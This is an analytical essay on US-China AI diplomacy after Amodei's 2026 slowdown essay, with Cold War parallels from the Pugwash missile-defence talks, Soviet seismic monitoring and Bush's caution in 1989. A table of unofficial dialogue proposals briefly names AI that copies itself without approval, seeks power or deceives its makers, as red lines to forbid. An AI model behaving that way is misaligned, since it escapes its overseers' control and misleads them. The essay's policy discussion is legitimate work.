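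A Chinese reader can follow the same reasoning and see that delaying China would give the United States time to be cautious. Amodei predicted that the measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years, and Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted that sentence. Yet he acknowledged that his third step needed Beijing's consent. He might answer that China will negotiate seriously only when it cannot win. But if the controls convince Beijing that the talks are a trap, they will have made the third step harder.

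Amodei once worried more about the race itself, warning in 2017 that a contest between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but complains that Amodei never explains how a lead in AI models would turn into military domination. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, which might tempt it to move against Taiwan or American companies.

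Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's essay within nine hours, according to the timeline in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Their support strengthened Amodei's case in the United States, but it also made the essay easier to present in China as the position of the whole American industry.

### The reply from Beijing

On 14 September the Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, the Associated Press reported. According to Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), he was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security, so he may have been objecting to fear of China. Much of the coverage abroad took him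 to be dismissing the dangers of AI.

The direct official response to the essay seems to have been Guo's short answer at a press conference, and most of the anger came from a newspaper. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's commerce ministry had also condemned the essay. But the Global Times article that Stan cites dates the ministry's remarks to some days before the essay, when the ministry was answering American accusations about distillation.

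Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial and said its real purpose was to curb China's development and keep China out of global AI governance. But the editorial also warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). A second article that day, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), quoted Chinese experts who said that no winner could escape AI's risks, which is much the same argument that American safety advocates make.

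Global Times also quoted a critic close to China's own safety advocates. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue Lan leads, said Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies partly to protect his own company from their cheap open models. Xiao may simply have believed this, or may also have wanted to avoid the risk of being associated with Amodei.

The charge of self-interest had some basis. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, reportedly to raise $100 billion, and the essay appeared the day after those plans became public. Global Times drew some of its best material from American opponents of a slowdown, among them David Sacks, a former White House AI official. He called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. But a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from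 it. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, criticised his motives but still said that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

Two days later, Chinese experts told the newspaper that Americans who wanted a slowdown and Americans who ruled one out were both trying to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted, "No company will actually slow down" (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Softer wording from Amodei would hardly have persuaded people who see containment in both positions. But the newspaper is nationalist and chose whom to quote, and Chinese officials may well draw finer distinctions.

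*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Hawks in both countries were telling their audiences that a slowdown would hand victory to the other country, but they probably had different slowdowns in mind. Trump seems to have meant one that only Americans would follow, while Global Times meant one that would freeze China in second place.

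### Did Chinese advocates lose ground?

The best evidence that they did is the mood among Chinese engineers. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Commenters on Chinese technology forums mostly agreed, and several news sites covered the post sympathetically. Zhang (2026) concludes in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that the Chinese who know American AI researchers best are starting to think those researchers are motivated only by hostility to China.

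Zhang relies on posts, articles and conversations, and people who comment online may not be typical. Liu's post came out a day after the essay, but he was mainly worried about a few companies controlling AI, a concern he could have written about at any time. He also described himself as trapped in a "cruel arms race" that would destroy his own profession. An American safety advocate might have agreed with much of what he wrote.

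Other evidence shows that official safety work continued. By 21 September Beijing had quietly released an updated AI risk framework, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Officials must have drafted most of it before 12 September, so its release shows only that the uproar did not stop them. American and Chinese security experts published joint proposals for nuclear-style safeguards that same week, as AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote his own essay about AI on 13 September. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. The first official dialogue on AI since 2024 followed within days.

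Nobody has published evidence that an adviser lost a post, or that a ministry dropped a safety rule, because of Amodei. Such things would happen in private, so the lack of published evidence is only weak evidence that they haven't happened. It is reasonable to infer that Chinese advisers now find it harder to recommend slowing down, at least in those words. Testing and human control are safer subjects because the government had already adopted them. Gao Wen's speech in December is consistent with the view that safety advocates have lost influence, but it is equally consistent with what Zhou Hongyi was saying three years earlier.

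Chinese experience with dangerous models may matter more than any American essay. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said Chinese companies could not yet perceive the risks that American ones were reporting, and should build faster. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer, who studies China's safety institutions at the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that Beijing's refusal reflects geopolitics rather than a permanent position, and that it may change as Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models. An alarming test result in Hangzhou would then give Chinese safety advocates an argument that did not depend on American claims.

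### Vance, Hegseth and the chip rule

American officials have also dismissed restraint altogether. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". China's new safety association made its debut at the same event. That May, Vance wondered in an interview whether an American pause would leave the country enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfectly aligned AI.

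Statements like Vance's and Hegseth's hurt Chinese safety advocates by making American restraint look unlikely. If they lower Bloc C's belief in American restraint from 0.65 to 0.5, Bloc C drops out even at its original threshold of 0.6. Amodei's essay instead reduces what China would gain if the Americans did hold back. But nobody can accuse a Chinese adviser who supports safety of repeating Vance's talking points, and the adviser can argue that China will win respect abroad by being the more responsible power.

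The chip rule that took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It restricts the remote access that Amodei had complained about, though there is no sign that his essay caused the rule. Still, a Chinese official looking back at the essay would see that within ten weeks Washington had tightened controls on China and had set no limit on how fast American companies could develop AI. The rule gave sceptics stronger evidence than an editorial, as the Bikini test had in 1946.

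### The case for controls anyway

Someone can accept all of this and still support the controls, because a company without enough computing power cannot train the largest models, whatever its staff think of Americans. If Beijing would refuse a slowdown on any terms, as Stalin probably would have refused a better Baruch Plan, lifting the controls would give up part of the American lead and gain nothing. The United States might also want to keep chips from China's military even if AI could never escape human control.

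The timing of Chinese policy gives this view some support. The United States imposed its first broad chip controls in October 2022. Every Chinese measure in the table above came later, and China also signed the Bletchley Declaration after that date. The controls evidently did not stop China from working on AI safety, though they may have kept it from doing more of that work with Americans.

The Cairo Review argues that the chip controls have blocked progress towards international safeguards, which cannot work without China. It also notes that companies such as DeepSeek built advanced models despite the controls. But those companies might have gone further with more chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that DeepSeek could become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power.

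The United States could also bargain with its export controls. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should use the threat of throttling China's AI to get a deal that binds both countries. This makes sense only if Washington would ease the pressure in return. Amodei's plan leaves less room for that, since he wants to widen the US lead during the years he considers most important. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the new incident hotline with China but still called for "holding the line on export controls".

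*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, faulted Amodei's language, arguing that China would not negotiate with people who called it a "grave danger". But Amodei had credited Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with the view that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and Chinese officials met Bessent to discuss AI incidents eight days after the essay appeared. Amodei's proposal kept the chip controls but did not ask China to slow down.

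## Scientists, private channels and the decision to stay quiet

Amodei wrote for Americans, but within days Global Times was quoting him to Chinese readers. Any public appeal meant to help safety advocates in a rival country can also reach the advocates' opponents. During the Cold War, some Americans and Soviets avoided this problem by arguing in private, by setting up something their counterparts could point to, or by saying very little in public.

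### How the case against missile defence reached Moscow

In the 1960s the Soviet Union built anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) around Moscow to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. Some American scientists thought these defensive weapons would make both countries less safe. If a country wants 100 of its warheads to reach its rival, and the rival builds a defence that stops half of them, the country can respond by building 200. If warheads cost less than interceptors, the rival has spent more and is no safer. ABMs also work best against the few missiles that survive a surprise attack, so in a crisis they give each side a reason to strike first.

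The scientists made this case at the Pugwash Conferences, private meetings of scientists from both blocs that began in 1957. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* finds good evidence that they changed at least one important mind, that of Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet delegation. He was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after several informal meetings with Americans. Frank von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989) credits Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, with helping to persuade their government.

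Soviet scientists could already read American articles against ABMs, but these mostly discussed American interests. In person, American scientists could explain why limiting ABMs would be good for the Soviet Union, answer objections and try again a few months later. Rani thinks Soviet scientists were also more likely to trust colleagues they knew than Soviet leaders were to trust American officials.

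American officials were less successful. At lunch in Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson had his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explain the case for limits to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Read's official summary, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, shows that Kosygin was unconvinced. McNamara had recently said in a speech that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, and this "commercial approach" shocked Kosygin. He also thought the Americans wanted to limit only defences, although McNamara and Johnson both told him they wanted to limit offensive weapons too. The National Security Archive (2021) describes him as "bemused".

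Two days later Johnson repeatedly asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet experts. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin replied that he saw little prospect of disarmament while the Vietnam war continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

That August, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, privately explained to Llewellyn Thompson, his American counterpart in Moscow, that he thought Johnson had been wrong to have McNamara speak in front of so many people. McNamara had been much more convincing when the two of them talked alone. Dobrynin also said that diplomats found it hard to defend an agreement because its opponents could raise technical points that diplomats couldn't dispute. Thompson took these opponents to be the Soviet military. A respected physicist could dispute such points, which may be why the Pugwash meetings mattered.

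At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting ABMs and a Soviet military official argued against it. Rani reports that their disagreement caught the attention of leaders in Moscow. In December, Soviet officials attended a smaller Soviet-American meeting that had grown out of Pugwash. The Soviet government agreed to arms talks in 1968, though its invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed them. In May 1972 Brezhnev and President Richard Nixon signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country only two defended sites.

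Scholars differ on how the American argument reached Soviet leaders. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, emphasises a group of American experts whose ideas became their government's negotiating position and then spread to the Soviet Union. Members of a Harvard-MIT arms control seminar around 1960 included Henry Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy, who both later became national security adviser. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, gives more credit to the Soviet scientists who took the argument home. The two accounts are compatible, but if Adler is right about the official route, Soviet leaders might have heard the same argument without Pugwash.

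Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to want a limit. Kosygin complained to Johnson at Glassboro that Soviet agencies were demanding more money for civilian projects than he could give them. In 1969 the US Senate narrowly approved an ABM system, so the Soviet Union faced a race against a richer country with better electronics. Soviet strategy was also moving from striking first in a crisis towards deterring an attack, and much of the pressure for this change came from the military. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration had mixed motives too, pursuing disarmament, stability and advantage in the same negotiation.

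Rani considers two possibilities about equally likely. Soviet leaders may have already given up on ABMs as a technology, in which case they would have signed anyway, or they may have still been hopeful, in which case the scientists' warnings were crucial. There is very little direct evidence of what the scientists told Soviet leaders. Dobrynin's remarks suggest that the scientists played a more modest role and may have mainly given officials who already wanted an agreement answers to the military's objections.

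### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan

When Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, American opponents of a test ban could still argue that the Soviet Union would cheat by testing underground. Scientists thought that seismometers near the test sites could detect even small explosions, but the Soviet government had always resisted foreign monitoring on its territory.

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, wrote to Reagan and Gorbachev in early 1986 to propose private monitoring stations in both countries. The Soviet foreign ministry found the idea unacceptable. Cochran was ready to give up, but a colleague suggested that he try the Soviet Academy of Sciences, whose vice president, Evgeny Velikhov, knew Gorbachev personally. Von Hippel, who was involved in the project, went with a delegation to see the foreign minister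 that April and remembered tea, cookies and polite statements. They then saw Velikhov, who asked, "Do you have any good ideas?"

The NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement on 28 May. Cochran recalled in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987) that Velikhov already had government approval for the basic idea. The Party's formal approval, the CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations* (1986), is dated 9 July, the day the first station began work. It accepted a memorandum from senior officials including the foreign minister, the defence minister, a deputy head of the KGB and the minister responsible for building nuclear weapons. Any of them could probably have obstructed the project, so Velikhov had secured ratification in Putnam's sense.

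By the end of August, American and Soviet scientists were running three stations about 200 kilometres from the test site in Kazakhstan. Their early data supported the view that a network of such stations could detect tests as small as one kiloton, even if someone tried to muffle them in a large underground cavity.

The stations could also help settle a dispute over the Reagan administration's accusation that the Soviet Union had broken a 150-kiloton limit. Seismic waves weaken more under Nevada than under Kazakhstan, so American formulas based on Nevada tests overestimated the size of Soviet explosions. For example, the Nevada formula put a 1965 American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons, when its actual yield was 80 (van der Vink and Paine, 1993, *The Politics of Verification*). Cochran reported that the new data, though preliminary, were consistent with Soviet compliance.

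The project had limits as a test of Soviet openness. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it made the scientists switch off the stations around each Soviet test. The stations could still show whether the method would detect a secret explosion, but they could not measure the announced ones. The Central Committee had also ordered publicity for the project in *Pravda* and on television. One American scientist said in the Los Angeles Times article *UC San Diego Seismologists* that he strongly suspected the Soviets had motives other than science, but thought the experiments would be valuable anyway.

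The American government was less accommodating than the Soviet one. It let the equipment leave the country but would not let Soviet seismologists visit the planned American stations unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of a measuring method the administration preferred. The Soviet government refused this condition, so the seismologists could stay only seven days and chose the Nevada sites while in California, using slides, maps and rock samples.

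The first station gave test-ban supporters in Washington a working example with which to answer the objection about verification. It was running a month before the House voted in August 1986 to cut off money for most tests. Von Hippel thinks the project probably had more political effect than Gorbachev's moratorium, because it showed that Moscow would accept monitors on its soil before it signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But he took part in the project, and the House had supported limits on nuclear weapons before any station existed.

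Better evidence about monitoring did not persuade people who opposed a test ban for other reasons. Van der Vink and Paine argue that American officials exaggerated the problems of seismic monitoring because they wanted to keep testing. In 1990 the Senate approved two older treaties with new checks, but President George H. W. Bush's administration said it needed to try out the checks for an indefinite period before considering any further limit. Paine worked for the NRDC, so he had an interest in this explanation, but the administration's conduct supports it. Congress finally imposed a nine-month halt to testing in 1992. By then Moscow had again stopped testing, France had stopped too, and the Soviet Union no longer existed.

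### Bush and the Berlin Wall

On 9 November 1989 East Germany opened the Berlin Wall. When reporters asked Bush why he did not seem elated, he said he was "not an emotional kind of guy". Richard Gephardt, the Democratic leader in the House, called him "inadequate to the moment". George Mitchell, Gephardt's counterpart in the Senate, wanted Bush to go to Berlin.

Bush later explained that he had not wanted to make trouble for Gorbachev with Soviet hardliners, who could use American triumphalism to argue that Gorbachev was giving away what the Soviet Union had won in the Second World War. The day after the Wall opened, Gorbachev had warned Western leaders that the situation could become chaotic. At their summit in Malta that December, Bush told Gorbachev that he had avoided jumping up and down on the Wall so as not to make trouble for him. Gorbachev said he had noticed and appreciated Bush's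 restraint.

The exchange in Malta is good evidence of Bush's motive because it came only weeks afterwards. It also shows a weakness of helping someone by staying quiet. A president might say little because he is considerate, undecided or indifferent, and Gorbachev could not be sure which until Bush told him in private.

Nobody can show that Bush's restraint protected Gorbachev. Soviet troops stayed in their barracks, and the next year Gorbachev accepted a united Germany in NATO, but West German money and the weakness of the East German state also influenced him. Hardliners still tried to overthrow him in August 1991, though they had many other grievances, including an economic crisis and a plan to give the Soviet republics more power.

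Bush's caution also hurt other reformers. On 1 August 1991 he warned Ukrainians in Kyiv against "suicidal nationalism", which pleased Gorbachev and angered supporters of independence. That December about 90 per cent of Ukrainian voters chose independence. By then Bush had lost much of their goodwill by backing Gorbachev, who was about to lose office.

Public support from abroad can sometimes protect a leader better than silence. *A global game of diplomacy* (Malis and Smith, 2019) models a foreign leader who decides whether to visit a government whose citizens may rebel. The visitor receives a concession worth *h* if the government survives and loses *l* in reputation if it falls. Ignoring any effect of the visit on the government's survival, the foreign leader gains from visiting only if the chance of survival is above *l*/(*h* + *l*). If *h* is 1 and *l* is 3, that chance must be above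 75 per cent.

Citizens who see a visit therefore learn that a well-informed outsider expects the government to survive. Suppose someone would gain 4 by joining a successful revolt and lose 6 by joining a failed one. That person will rebel only if they think the chance of success is above 60 per cent. A visit that lowers their estimate from 65 to 55 per cent keeps them at home, and each person who stays at home gives others another reason not to rebel. If the visitor also brings money or weapons, the government becomes harder to overthrow.

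In the model, visits can also look more useful than they are because foreign leaders prefer to visit governments that are already secure. Those governments would tend to last longer even if visits had no effect. The United States secretly helped the Somoza government in Nicaragua until it fell in 1979, but stopped top-level visits after 1973.

Gorbachev's position in 1989 was different because his most dangerous opponents were Soviet officials and officers who thought he was giving too much to the Americans. A visit by Bush to the Wall would have supported their complaint, whatever it suggested about Gorbachev's strength. Chinese advisers who favour AI safety are in a position more like Gorbachev's than like that of the leaders in Malis and Smith's model. An American senator's praise cannot make Xue Lan's job in Beijing more secure, but it may give his rivals a reason to question his loyalty.

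### Unofficial talks on AI

Chinese and Western scientists have been trying something like Pugwash for AI since 2023. The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first, at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Geoffrey Hinton, Xue Lan and Fu Ying have taken part in later ones. The participants talk in private and then publish a signed statement.

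| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Register and audit advanced models, and spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements between governments on reporting incidents and preparing for emergencies |
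| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines that countries can verify, and proof of safety from developers before they deploy powerful systems |

Some of these proposals resemble later policies, such as the red lines in the framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, and the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to set up. But scientists and companies were already discussing red lines elsewhere, and officials could have got the idea of an incident channel from the 1963 hotline. To show that the dialogues influenced either policy, a researcher would need a draft, memo or official's account that mentions them.

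It is also hard to tell whether private talks contributed to the clearest government commitment before 2026, Xi's understanding with Biden on nuclear weapons. Experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua have held private talks on military AI since 2019. These talks cannot explain the American position, which the Pentagon had already published in 2022. They might have helped to persuade Beijing, but nobody outside the Chinese government has seen how it reached its decision, and Biden's officials had also been raising the subject directly.

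Some meetings have been more secret. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* revealed that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met twice in Geneva in 2023 with experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions. The White House and the Chinese government knew about the talks.

American and Chinese security experts proposed nuclear-style safeguards in September 2026. Trump and Xi had already agreed to the official dialogue in May, so the proposals could not have led to it. The experts' ideas may still influence what officials discuss, since the dialogue has few details so far.

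An AI version of the seismic project would probably help American advocates more than another joint statement would. For example, a Chinese company could let American researchers test one of its most advanced models for loss of control before release and publish the results. Advocates could cite the tests without asking anyone to trust Xi. But both governments would have to approve, and opponents could fairly ask whether the company had hidden its most dangerous model.

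### Who can reach the people who decide

The Cold War scientists had more success in Moscow than in Washington. In 1983, after Reagan announced his missile defence plan, Velikhov and his colleagues set out to repeat the ABM discussions in reverse, founding a committee to persuade Americans that missile defence would be counterproductive. They also published a book on how to defeat a space-based system cheaply. Von Hippel, who worked with them, judged their direct influence on the American debate "negligible".

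The Soviet scientists had failed to persuade Americans directly, but they had more influence at home. They helped persuade Gorbachev to announce that the Soviet Union would answer with cheap countermeasures instead of building its own defences in space. American critics of Reagan's plan could use this announcement because it weakened his supporters' argument that the Soviets would deploy such defences first if the United States did not hurry.

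Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, attributes the difference to the scientists' position in each system. Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave a few of them privileged access, while American scientists had to compete with other groups for officials' attention. American politics offered more openings to popular movements. When the Soviet system opened up after 1989, more people could speak, and a single well-placed adviser had less influence. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, observed that activists and foreign groups became freer to promote their ideas but found it harder to get them adopted.

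Private contacts can also help foreigners understand how the United States makes decisions. In April 1985 the Soviet Union was refusing to cut offensive weapons unless Reagan gave up his missile defence plan. Jeremy Stone, the head of the Federation of American Scientists, told Soviet colleagues in Moscow that this was backwards. He argued that once both countries were cutting their missiles, Americans would lose interest in paying for a defence against them. He told them what would help his own side in Washington, which they could hardly have learned from Reagan's officials.

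In China, Xue and Zeng Yi also have ready access to the government. But Evangelista doubts that the Soviet comparison fits China closely. Chinese and American scholars have far more contact than Soviet and American ones did, so a Chinese scientist who knows Americans is not unusual. He also asks whether Chinese leaders would follow scientists' advice if the security services opposed it.

The dialogues have weaker links to government on the American side. Two of their most famous Western participants, Bengio and Hinton, work in Canada. Russell works in the United States, but like any American professor he has to compete with companies, campaigners and defence officials for a senator's time. A Chinese participant could make a sincere and useful offer in private, and it might never reach anyone in Washington who could respond.

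### The price of secrecy

Keeping talks private protects participants who would be in trouble if their opponents heard them, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out whether the talks did any good. In 1972 Millionshchikov credited proposals discussed at Pugwash with contributing to six agreements, including the ABM Treaty. He had led the Soviet group and was writing for the Academy's leadership, so he had reason to be generous about its influence. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists the private nature of the meetings among the obstacles that historians still face. Foundations that fund AI dialogues today have the same trouble judging what their money achieves.

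Secrecy also hides whose interests the participants serve. The Soviet government tried to use the early Pugwash meetings for propaganda, and one Soviet participant was a KGB agent. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sent staff to Geneva, would gain or lose from any rule their staff discussed there. The staff were unelected, and Congress had no public record to help it judge whether they were asking for safety or for an advantage over competitors.

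Private talks can do more damage than public ones if they are discovered. When critics attacked Sanders for a public event, his supporters could answer with a transcript of what Xue and Zeng had said. If a newspaper had uncovered the same conversation held in private, he would have had much more trouble proving that nobody had made a secret bargain.

Staying quiet also creates a conflict between advocates in the two countries. A Chinese adviser may be safer if no American ever quotes him, but American advocates need Chinese voices to answer the claim that China does not care about AI safety. To address this, the International Dialogues publish the participants' names and the agreed text but keep the discussion private. Participants can disown anything they said except the statement they signed, and Chinese participants can decide in advance what they will let Americans quote.
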